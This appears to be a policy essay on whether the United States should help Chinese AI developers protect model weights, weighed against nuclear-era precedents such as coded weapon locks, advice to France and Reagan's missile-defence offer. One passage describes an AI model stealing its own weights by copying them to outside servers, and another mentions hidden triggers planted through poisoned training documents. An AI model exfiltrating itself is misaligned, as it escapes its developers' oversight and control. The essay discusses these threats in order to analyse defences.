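# Sharing AI Model Weight Protection with Rival Developers: The Nuclear Security Precedents

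## Weight protection and the proposal to share it with rivals

Weight protection is the set of technical, physical and personnel measures that keep people from copying an AI model without its developer's permission. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model. American developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have good reason to protect their weights, and Chinese developers have some reason to do the same. But if American developers tighten their security, the Chinese government may conclude that the United States wants a permanent advantage. One proposed remedy is an American offer to help Chinese developers protect their own weights. There are loose precedents from the nuclear age, when the United States at times helped other states, including its main enemy, guard nuclear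 weapons and materials.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

The weight file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner is interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and a former OpenAI board member. Smuggling out that much data is hard but possible. A thief who succeeds gets the model's capabilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. The thief can also alter the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards, then train the model further in harmful fields. The developer cannot take the stolen copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American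 policy research institute RAND, reported that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked irreversibly.

Someone who steals model weights still needs hardware to run them, and the number of copies they can run depends on how many advanced chips they have. Stealing chip designs helps little, as Toner notes, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading-edge chips.

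The thief also lacks the people who built the model. The finished model does not contain the recipe that produced it, and much of that recipe is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), also at CSET, gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Building one from stolen designs is difficult, and keeping it running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. Lohn adds that this barrier is getting lower because companies now write down their know-how for AI agents to use, and hackers can copy those documents.

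Finally, a thief gets only the current model, while the developer goes on to build the next one. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, so a single theft might gain a Chinese developer roughly that much time, and the gap would start to reopen with the next release. The exception is a model that can do AI research by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think that thousands of copies of such a model could compress years of progress into months, so a thief with enough chips would not need to steal later versions.

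### Theft, distillation and open release

A developer can benefit from another's model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and companies now use it routinely to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Distillation becomes adversarial when a competitor signs up as a customer, sends a model great numbers of questions and trains on the answers. The three leading American companies have accused Chinese firms of doing this. Toner is firm that a competitor cannot steal a whole model this way. Distillation lets the competitor speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by supplying training data.

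Weight protection does nothing against distillation, because the distiller never accesses the weights. Developers defend against distillation by monitoring for suspicious accounts and restricting access, but Toner warns that these measures also catch legitimate customers.

Open release is a third route, in which the developer chooses to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, leaving nothing to steal. A developer that publishes its best model needs protection only for weights it has not yet released or decides to keep. This matters for any offer to China. Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that American companies once led in open models but have lost that lead to Chinese companies, and that even major American firms now run Chinese models on their own servers.

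Most known thefts from the AI industry have been of something other than weights. Toner lists three cases. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company builds its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading AI laboratories. Better staff screening might have helped in the Google case, but securing the weights would not have prevented any of the three thefts.

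### Who might take the weights

Rival states are the most capable thieves, though they may be less eager to steal weights than Americans assume. Lohn describes China's motives as mixed. Chinese firms compete for reach, with free models that are good enough for most uses, while American firms compete to build the most capable system regardless of cost. Chinese authorities block American AI services and distrust foreign models. They have some reason for distrust, since researchers have shown that as few as 250 planted documents can put a hidden trigger into a model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that American developers exploit this distrust by announcing, truthfully or not, that their weights contain backdoors. But Lohn thinks the temptation to steal is growing, because the best models now give an edge in hacking. When he testified, Anthropic was keeping its model Mythos from general use,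 so stealing it was the only way China could learn what the model was capable of.

Criminals and terrorists have fewer means, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear them more. They think the worst outcome is a public leak of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because nobody can reverse a leak and terrorists are far more likely than a government to use a bioweapon. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which calls for a national effort to reach the highest grade of weight protection, predicts that AI models will narrow the gap in means by strengthening the weaker attackers.

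Insiders do not have to break in. Some sell secrets. Others are pressured into sharing them. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a researcher visits their home country, and officials won't let them fly back until they hand over confidential research ideas. Others act on principle, because they believe that everyone should have the technology or even that AI systems should be free.

Finally, a model skilled enough at hacking could steal its own weights by copying them to servers outside its developer's control. The countermeasures in *Superintelligence Strategy* include cutting the computers off from outside networks and training the model to be worse at hacking. Rivals' interests are closest on this threat, because a model that escaped from either China or the United States would be a problem for the other country, whatever the state of relations between the two governments.

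### Why protection can alarm a rival

International relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma. One state's measures to protect itself make another feel less safe, the second responds in kind, and both end up worse off although neither meant to attack. John Herz coined the term in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and also when states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Non-offensive defence, which European peace researchers developed in the later Cold War, aims to meet the second condition. A state arms itself so that it can hold its own territory but cannot invade anyone else's, for instance with fixed fortifications and short-range anti-tank missiles instead of tank divisions.

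Protecting weights can threaten a rival even though it is defensive, as missile shields did. Those shields frightened both superpowers because a state that can stop retaliation can strike first at less risk. Whether a defence is threatening therefore depends on what else the defender owns. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the same parallel. They describe a standoff, called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power refrains from a bid for AI dominance because the other could sabotage it. The standoff depends on each side being able to see into the other's projects and damage them, if necessary by tampering with the weights. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit missile defences, and Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding against fortifying giant datacentres. They think rumours of such a fortified datacentre could be enough to start a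 crisis.

That passage is about physical attack, but they apply the same argument to protecting weights. They say that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take years, drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and raise the risk of escalation. So they recommend protection that stops terrorists and insiders but does not try to stop the strongest states. This answers the dilemma by leaving the rival able to break in, but other attackers may eventually be able to break in too. If AI makes lesser attackers stronger, as the Institute for Progress expects, they will soon be able to beat defences that only a superpower can beat today.

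American advocates of stronger protection have mostly not tried to reassure China. Covino and Delaney's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* opens with the rivalry between the United States and China, says China is only seven to ten months behind, and treats security as a condition of keeping the American lead. The Institute for Progress writes of securing "America's strategic AI assets". Policy has moved in the same direction. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a letter of 12 June 2026 in which the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A reader in Beijing could fairly take all this as evidence of a plan to stay ahead. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that the more firmly the United States commits to holding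 back Chinese AI in the long run, the less reason China has to accept any agreement.

But these are Western guesses about how China would react. If Lohn is right that China cares more about reach than about the frontier, it may be less alarmed than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose.

### The argument for an offer

Sharing the means of protection is an attempt to have strong security without the alarm. As an argument it has four steps:

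1. Each side is harmed if third parties steal the other side's weights.
2. A state can pass on the know-how for protecting weights without passing on the capability to build better models.
3. A state that sought dominance would not offer such help.
4. So an offer shows that the state's own protection aims at theft.

Later sections test each step, first against the nuclear cases and then against what is known of the techniques and of Chinese developers.

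Step 1 rests on the same reasoning as American help to Russia after the Soviet collapse, when the Nunn–Lugar programme helped to contain poorly guarded nuclear and chemical material. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that programme as a reason to urge China to keep track of its AI chips, since neither country gains when dangerous items go missing. The reasoning extends fairly naturally from chips to weights, except where the Chinese developer intends to publish the weights anyway.

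RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary on AI safety in general, raises the best-developed doubts about step 2. Many safety techniques also make models more capable or more useful. Training a model on human ratings can instil Communist Party ideology as readily as liberal values, a test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack, and research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. RAND therefore prefers to limit cooperation to less technical matters such as risk management and incident reporting. It accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most of the same secrets, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter.

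Weight protection is probably safer to share than RAND's examples, because a rule that two people must approve every copy of a file doesn't make a model more capable. Another of RAND's worries does apply, though. American officials declined to share nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A developer that trusts its security might likewise build or deploy a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

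Step 4 can be no stronger than step 3, which is a claim about motives. A state seeking dominance might still make the offer, either for show or to learn how its rival's defences work. Such a state would also have its own reasons to keep Chinese weights away from terrorists.

### The nuclear analogy in AI policy

The idea of borrowing from nuclear security predates the present worry about weights by several years. In 2020 Jason Matheny, then director of CSET and later head of RAND, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorisation.

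The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Eric Schmidt chaired and Matheny served on, made a similar suggestion about autonomous weapons in its 2021 final report. The Commission opposed a global ban on these weapons, partly because no state could verify one, and looked for other ways to lower the risks. It recommended funding research on features that would resist proliferation, such as standard ways to stop unauthorised users from operating a weapon. It added, tentatively, that "if appropriate, these methods could be shared with Russia and China" to prevent such weapons from spreading or slipping out of control. The summary on the Commission's website, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, includes the recommendation but omits the sentence about Russia and China.

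Both Matheny and the Commission were concerned with safety and control over use, and neither proposed helping a rival protect its model weights from theft. This difference affects how far the precedent applies. A PAL is part of the weapon, so a thief who steals the weapon still has to defeat the lock. Unencrypted copies of weights have no such lock, and copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

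## American sharing of nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union and France

In the early 1960s, American officials and scientists told the Soviet Union, mostly in public, about the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, but handed over no equipment. A decade later, other American officials secretly gave France far more detailed help with its missiles and warheads. They did not share American warhead designs, even though France was an ally.

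### What the locks do

A permissive action link (PAL) sits in a nuclear weapon's arming circuits and blocks their signals until someone enters the right code. A thief with enough skill and time might still take the weapon apart for its plutonium or uranium. Other parts of the weapon, not the PAL, are designed to keep it from exploding in an accident such as a fire or plane crash.

Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists four groups that the locks should stop: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are acting under pressure, and America's allies. The allies were the original worry. By 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, some on allied aircraft guarded by only a few American soldiers. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed a crash programme of locks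 for these weapons, and Kennedy ordered it in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (June 1962). In the same order, the White House told the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the warheads, to start urgent research on more advanced locks.

The first PALs were electromechanical switches that opened with a short numerical code. A four-digit code has 10,000 values, and someone who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later versions used six digits and then twelve, and they locked up after a few wrong entries. If a six-digit version allowed ten tries, a guesser would have one chance in 100,000. Some versions accept several codes, so that a commander can release some weapons and leave the rest locked.

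A thief might also ignore the code and wire around the lock. Engineers therefore moved the lock deep inside the warhead and added features that disable the weapon if someone tampers with it. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who said that bypassing the lock should be as hard as removing someone's tonsils without going through the mouth.

These improvements made the locks harder to share. Describing a coded switch reveals little about the bomb it controls, but drawings of a lock built into the warhead also reveal part of the warhead's design.

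### How the idea reached Moscow

The idea was public before Kennedy gave his order. The *Saturday Evening Post*, a mass-circulation weekly, published an article about it in 1961, which Soviet diplomats in Washington could have read.

The magazine article was unofficial, but in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a speech to an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in the hope that the Soviet Union would take similar steps. Kennedy's order six months earlier had been stamped "Secret, Restricted Data". McNaughton made the purpose of the locks public, but how they worked stayed secret.

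The Cuban Missile Crisis had ended only weeks before. The Soviet Union had put both medium-range and tactical nuclear missiles in Cuba (Kramer, 1995, *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*). Tactical missiles are short-range battlefield weapons, and a Soviet commander facing an American invasion would have been under great pressure to fire them. As far as historians know, the warheads had no coded locks. Moscow relied on its orders to the commander and on storing the warheads apart from the missiles. The Americans did not learn about the tactical warheads until decades later, but the crisis had already made it easy to imagine a nuclear war that neither government had ordered. PALs had begun as a way to control weapons on allied bases, but the crisis gave Washington a strong reason to want them on Soviet weapons too.

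In 1963 Americans discussed the subject with Soviet scientists in person, first at the Pugwash conference and then at a meeting in Chicago. The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both blocs, who attended as individuals and could speak more freely than diplomats. Unlike a speech, a conversation lets the listener ask questions and the speaker find out what the listener already knows. Some of what the Americans had to share involved no technology, such as their forces' two-man rule, under which nobody is ever alone with a nuclear weapon or able to launch one without a second person. A government can explain a rule like that in full without revealing anything about its weapons.

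There were still reasons to say nothing about the locks. An adversary who learns how a lock works can begin to work out how to defeat it, although learning only that the lock exists is little help. A Soviet command that trusted its locks might also keep more weapons ready to fire, a worry that arose again later about Pakistan. American commanders feared that a lock would jam, or that the code would fail to arrive, when they had a valid order to fire. The United States was also recommending to Moscow a device that it had not yet agreed to put on its own main missile force. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials were still putting off a decision on PALs for Minuteman, the new long-range missile based in the United States, until they had a feasibility report.

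The Soviet Union eventually used similar locks. After the Cold War, Soviet and Russian officers described coded blocking devices on their strategic missiles, though some older short-range weapons probably had weaker protection or none. It is unclear how much the American disclosures contributed. They came first, but Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want locks. They had never trusted the army with free access to nuclear warheads, had long kept the warheads under separate custodians, and had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. A combination lock is also an obvious idea that Soviet engineers could have had without help. The disclosures may have let supporters of locks in Moscow point out that the American military had accepted them, but the evidence for a larger influence is mainly the timing.

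RAND cites the episode as an example of Cold War cooperation and as evidence that contact between experts makes later cooperation possible. The word "cooperation" overstates what happened, which was an article, a speech and some conversations. The Soviets received a concept and had to design, build and test any locks themselves. This kept American secrets safe, but the Americans could not check whether the Soviets had built locks or how well they worked.

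### Why the United States helped France

Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, opposed the French nuclear force. An April 1964 directive banned all American help to the French weapons programme, as Lodal and Sonnenfeldt later reminded their superiors in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. Richard Nixon changed this policy, and Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, dates the change to 1970 in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*. Nixon's government reasoned that it could not stop the French programme and might as well be involved in it. It also expected that a stronger French force would add to the Western deterrent and that Washington would learn more about what France was building.

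In March 1971 Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, presented Nixon with three kinds of help for France: advanced computers, technical assistance with ballistic missiles, and nuclear safety (Kissinger, *Military Cooperation with France*, 1971). Nixon agreed to limited missile assistance, on the condition that it did not "provide France with a distinct new capability" (Wilson Center, *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'*, 1971). The following month Kissinger reminded the secretaries of state and defence that the decisions were secret and told them to prepare guidelines in case the news got out (Kissinger, *Military Cooperation with France, NSDM's 103 and 104*, 1971).

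The safety talks were the closest French counterpart to the PAL disclosures. *Military Relations with France* (Rogers, 1971), a cable from the secretary of state, contained a letter to the French that set out which safety procedures and systems the two sides could discuss and ruled out any data on weapon design. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held a hearing before the talks began. Eliot (1971), in *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy Hearings on Projected Nuclear Safety Talks*, reported that members asked who had proposed the talks and how they would affect relations with Moscow, and that most were in favour, except Senator Symington. There had been two conferences by early 1973. Laird, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, reported that both sides had found them useful and that the Americans had had no real trouble keeping within their instructions.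 Because Congress had to hear about the safety talks first, they started later than the missile assistance, and French missiles had begun to get more reliable before the two sides discussed warhead safety.

The French seem to have valued help with safety less than operational help. In 1974 General Wickham, an aide to the defence secretary, noted that French political authorities did not think the programme on safety and warhead handling particularly valuable (State Department, *France, 1973–1976*). That April, Donald Cotter told Wickham that the talks had dealt mostly with safety, while the French mainly wanted more operational help (Cotter 1974, *Nuclear Safety Talks with France*). Cotter had worked on the first PALs as an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that developed them. Whether the talks covered coded locks is unclear, because the memoranda refer only to safety techniques and devices.

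### What American law allowed

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the material inside them. The first version of the Act, the McMahon Act of 1946, barred the government from sharing it even with Britain, which had helped build the first atomic bombs. In 1958 Congress relaxed the rule for close allies, with Britain in mind.

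In September 1973, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger read the conditions for sharing aloud to the French armed forces minister, Robert Galley. The president had to determine that sharing would not create an unreasonable risk, and the ally had to be making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security". The second condition was awkward because France had left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. Schlesinger thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty was less of a barrier, but he foresaw embarrassment if France used American help and then tested a bomb in the open air. Scowcroft (1973) sent the record of the meeting to Kissinger in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

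So the law did not rule France out. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), Kissinger told Galley in July 1973 that France was in theory as eligible as Britain, but that in practice there would be more resentment. He expected Congress to resist, newspapers to campaign against the help, and critics to say that it undermined the arms limitation talks with Moscow. He also said that nearly all his colleagues would be horrified to learn that the conversation was taking place.

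### Negative guidance

Galley thought French missiles were about fifteen years behind and wanted American help to bring them up to the standard of Poseidon, the newest American submarine missile. He added that guidelines would be helpful even if the Americans could not give him technology. General Vernon Walters, who was interpreting, described this as showing the French the dead ends. Kissinger liked the idea. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) records him saying at a second meeting in August that where the Americans could not give information, they could still criticise. He suggested something like a seminar, in which the French would describe three possibilities and the Americans would tell them which were wrong or too complicated.

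Officials called this negative guidance. They planned to use it first on the French hydrogen bomb's trigger, the small fission bomb that sets off the main fusion stage. France had three possible approaches and wanted to know which to pursue. In *Nuclear Cooperation with France*, Sonnenfeldt (1973) sent Kissinger a Pentagon plan that gave the task to John Foster, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who was to handle it personally starting in mid-October.

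Telling France which of three approaches was right took less than two bits of information, but the answer drew on hundreds of American nuclear tests and could spare France the cost of developing the two wrong designs. Scowcroft told Kissinger that this answer was apparently France's most urgent need and the help that would save it the most time and money.

To get the advice, the French had to disclose their own work first. Galley offered to present all their atomic data and called this a sign of great trust in Foster, who had dealt with Galley's colleague Jean Blancard since 1971. RAND's point about experts fits this case better than the Soviet one. Having the French disclose first also suited the Americans, who could learn about a French warhead without revealing one of their own.

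The legality of this help is still open to dispute. Schlesinger thought the Americans could probably give negative guidance without legal difficulty, but he called the matter delicate, and the Pentagon was uneasy about going ahead without a formal presidential determination. The American political scientist Richard Ullman made the programme public in 1989, drawing on interviews with former officials (History News Network, 2011). He argued that the help "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". President George H. W. Bush's administration replied that it had been entirely consistent with the Act, and that it was confidential but not covert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Tertrais thinks that on some issues Washington may have violated the spirit of the law and at times the letter. He adds that a 1985 agreement on the safety, security and reliability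 of nuclear activities gave the cooperation a proper legal basis.

### Why an ally did not get designs

Ullman contrasts the French programme with the British one, in which the American and British governments routinely exchange weapon designs. France asked for help with warhead design in January 1975, and Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, advised President Ford to avoid that subject. A formal programme would need the approval of Congress. Kissinger also warned that some items on the French list risked exposing sensitive features of American strategic systems. In Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, the president widened the safety talks to cover underground testing, so that France would stop testing in the open air. He allowed the French to see secret information for this purpose, but no Restricted Data.

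Even safety equipment could reveal a warhead's design. A device that fits inside a warhead has to suit the warhead's shape, wiring and firing system, so a competent engineer can infer details of the design from the device. The Pentagon's 1973 plan allowed Americans to discuss specific safety devices only "to the extent the French will not infer U.S. warhead design approaches".

Holding back also gave the Americans leverage. Sonnenfeldt noted that the 1973 programme would create some French dependence and let Washington control the pace and amount of advice. In February 1975 Kissinger told Schlesinger that they had to "dribble this out so we look forthcoming but maintain control and leverage". After a quarrel with France over energy policy in early 1974, Pentagon officials planned to freeze or slow the safety programme along with the missile programme. This made little sense if the safety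 talks were meant to prevent a nuclear accident, because a French accident would have been just as bad during a quarrel.

Galley told Schlesinger that France had chosen to make all its own weapons, unlike the British, who bought American missiles. He wanted help to avoid false starts, and stressed that he did not want details of actual American warheads. Tertrais writes that, as far as is publicly known, the United States never gave France a warhead design or anything else that France could not have developed alone. The written evidence for this is limited, since Galley also promised that the help would leave no written trace.

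### How much a yes can transfer

The United States gave the Soviet Union in 1963 and France in 1973 only information, not warhead parts, but the information was much more useful to France. McNaughton could describe PALs publicly because anyone who heard the description would still have to do nearly all the work of building one. The French already had designs, test results and factories, and lacked only the knowledge of which design would succeed. Brief advice can give a recipient that far along much of the help a blueprint would give a beginner.

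Two of Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, faced this problem in the late summer of 1975. The Pentagon had accepted samples of French materials for re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. An underground test in Nevada that October could expose the samples to radiation relevant to surviving Soviet missile defences, and another opportunity was unlikely for four or five years. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt were willing to put the samples in the test hole, on condition that nobody told the French the results or even that the samples had been there. But they explained that the French needed only confirmation that the materials were acceptable, and they thought it would be extremely difficult to keep an overenthusiastic Pentagon official from giving it.

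## Reagan's offer to share missile defence with the Soviet Union

In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan offered to share a defence against nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union if the American programme to develop one succeeded. This was a much bigger offer than the advice American officials had given France in the 1970s, a little at a time, to keep their leverage. Reagan hoped his offer would show that the programme was not a bid for superiority. The same hope lies behind offering Chinese developers help with weight protection.

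Reagan offered to share a system for shooting down missiles in flight. The system would not have protected Soviet warheads from theft. It would also have weakened the American deterrent, whereas locks on Soviet warheads did the United States no harm. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, never accepted the offer.

### Why Moscow feared a shield

In a televised speech in March 1983, Reagan asked whether the United States could stop relying on the threat of retaliation and instead intercept missiles before they landed. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that the press called Star Wars, followed. Its scientists studied lasers, particle beams and other ways of destroying missiles, including some based in space. The Nuclear Museum quotes George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, who later wrote that the Soviets were "genuinely alarmed".

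A hypothetical example shows why a missile defence could look like preparation for attack. Suppose the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads and an American shield stops 90 per cent of those that arrive. If the Soviet Union launches them all, 1,000 get through and the shield saves nobody. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of the Soviet warheads on the ground, only 1,000 are left to retaliate, and 100 get through. That would still be a catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine a president accepting it, but Soviet planners had to consider the worst case.

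Gorbachev made this argument when he met Reagan at Geneva in November 1985. According to the American notes in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985), he said that any shield can be pierced, so this one "only makes sense if it is to defend against a retaliatory strike". The next day he added that weapons built to hit missiles might also hit the ground, and that the Soviet Union could never be sure.

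### Geneva, November 1985

Within a week of his 1983 speech, Reagan told reporters that a future president could offer the Soviet Union the same missile defence, to prove that neither side still needed its missiles. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, said in a televised debate that he would not share America's most advanced technology with Moscow.

Reagan made the offer in person at Geneva. He said that if anyone managed to develop the technology, the two countries should share it, neither should deploy it before the other, and both should cut their offensive weapons at the same time. He also proposed what he called open laboratories, which could begin at once. Scientists from each side would visit the other's laboratories to check that nobody was designing offensive weapons.

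While the two leaders talked privately in a boathouse, their aides argued in the main house. Georgy Korniyenko, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, pointed out that the system would take many years to develop and asked whether the next president would think as Reagan did. By then the weapons would exist, and he thought it naive to expect other countries to rely on what an American administration might do in 10 or 15 years. Shultz replied that sharing would be in America's own interest, because a shield on only one side would frighten the other and make both less safe.

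Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, conceded that no administration could bind its successors, but he took comfort that both sides had kept observing an arms agreement after it expired, apparently meaning the SALT limits on long-range missiles and bombers. Six months later Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing those limits, and blamed Soviet violations.

On the second day, according to the White House record, Gorbachev asked Reagan with some emotion why he would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan answered that no individual could ask Americans to rely on his personal faith instead of sound defence. That was reasonable, but Gorbachev could have said the same about Reagan's promise to share. Instead, he said that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. France, for example, had been refused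 warhead designs.

Gorbachev was willing to open the laboratories only if the two sides first banned space weapons. He would help to verify that ban, but not the weapons' development.

### What Reagan's officials thought

Few of Reagan's officials seem to have worked out what sharing would involve. His science adviser, George Keyworth, wanted the two countries to control a space-based defence jointly. In October 1985, Keyworth and Meyer, a CIA official, wrote a paper for the agency's director, William Casey. According to a source note in the State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, Meyer told Casey that he and Keyworth had left out a paragraph on the technology of joint control because it would confuse the reader. "Our basic point is that this is a political proposal," he wrote. In May 1986, one of Casey's managers advised him to send someone with "political savvy" to the White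 House study group on sharing to look after Casey's interests, according to memos published as the CIA's *Sharing SDI* (1986).

In July 1986, Poindexter gave Reagan the group's findings in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The group had rejected joint control because the Soviets might secretly disable the system or learn how to defeat it. Its criteria for judging other schemes were whether they would credibly show that the United States did not seek superiority, be consistent with American policy on technology transfer, and be invulnerable to countermeasures.

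It is difficult to see what could have met all three. American policy was to keep advanced technology away from the Soviet Union, and a rival who understands a defence well enough to run it already knows much of what is needed to defeat it. Three months before Reagan repeated the offer at Reykjavik, the options still under study ranged from handing over research results to handing over the technology of the whole system.

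Reagan was more definite. According to Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger's notes of a June 1986 meeting, printed as the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, the president ruled out SDI as a bargaining chip but asked for anything else that would show he did not want a first-strike capability. The following week, in private guidance that appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Reagan wrote that the Soviets "genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage" and set out steps to change their minds. Each side would invite the other to watch its tests. Neither would deploy anything until they had agreed to reduce ballistic missiles. Once tests had shown that a system worked, its owner would share it.

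The Pentagon's policy chief, Fred Iklé, did not accept that the Soviets needed much reassurance. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*, he told Weinberger that Moscow knew the United States could not deploy a shield for many years, and that Soviet experts knew attacking the ground from orbit would be foolishly expensive. He thought the Soviets were complaining to slow the programme.

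Iklé was probably right in part. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev said that SDI was not a military concern at present. But he had longer-term reasons to worry. The CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* (1987) concluded that Moscow had little confidence that it could compete in space-based defences over the next decade. Gorbachev had also told Reagan at Geneva that researchers tend to find things they did not expect.

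### Reykjavik, October 1986

On the first afternoon at Reykjavik, Reagan read from a prepared paper that the United States would immediately sign a treaty committing itself to "share the benefits of strategic defense" in conjunction with eliminating ballistic missiles. His guidance in June had been to share the system itself. "Benefits" was vaguer, and could have meant little more than living in a world without ballistic missiles. Reagan was less guarded in conversation, saying that he wanted everyone to have the defence and that if the Soviets came up with a better one, they could give it to the United States.

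Gorbachev replied that he could not take Reagan's offer to share seriously. According to the White House record, he said the Americans would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. Sharing advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution", and he did not expect one. Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

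*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) compared the American and Soviet transcripts of the summit and found differences in wording and detail but no direct contradictions.

The talks broke down the next day over testing. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences was still in force, and the two governments disagreed about how much SDI research it allowed. The Soviet record, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), includes the last American proposal, which did not mention sharing. Under it, both sides would stay in the treaty for ten years and eliminate all their offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, after which either could deploy defences.

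Gorbachev wanted the Americans to confine their testing to the laboratory for those ten years, and said he would sign in two minutes if Reagan agreed. Reagan refused because he had promised the American public not to give up SDI. He also remarked that the leaders in office ten years later might decide the system cost too much. Leaders who could make that choice could also decide not to share the system.

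### Why Gorbachev did not believe it

Reagan was promising to share a system that did not exist, so he gave up almost nothing by making the promise, and it was not yet what theorists call a costly signal. A treaty would have made the promise firmer, but the missile defence treaty had a withdrawal clause, and Iklé's memo in June had listed invoking it "relatively early" as one of the American options. Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, had said at Geneva that people make agreements and can abrogate them.

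Gorbachev had better evidence in Washington's treatment of ordinary machinery. The United States and its allies coordinated their bans on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called Cocom. An article in the files of the Reagan Library describes how Iklé flew to Tokyo in December 1986, two months after Reykjavik, to confront the Japanese government over large machine tools that Toshiba Machine had sold to the Soviets. Gorbachev's remark about milk factories was probably an exaggeration, since American controls mainly targeted goods with military uses. But a government that objected so strongly to the sale of machine tools was unlikely to give away space lasers.

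The recipients of such an offer will judge it against everything else the giver refuses to sell them. Chinese officials, for example, would judge American help with weight protection against American controls on AI chips. Reagan's officials had seen the conflict between offering to share missile defence and restricting other technology, since the study group had made consistency with technology transfer policy one of its criteria. They had not resolved it by the time he went to Reykjavik.

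Even if Gorbachev had believed the offer, a shared shield would have given both countries the same advantage from striking first. In the invented example above, each could destroy most of the other's missiles and stop most of the rest, so in a crisis each would have more reason to fire before the other did. Reagan also proposed eliminating ballistic missiles, which would solve this problem, but Shevardnadze had already asked at Geneva why anyone would need a shield once the weapons were gone. Reagan compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons, a comparison Gorbachev said he had heard ten times.

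Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiators at Reykjavik that their position required "an exceptional level of trust". He meant the whole package, in which the Soviet Union would give up its missiles while American testing continued.

### Whether Reagan meant it

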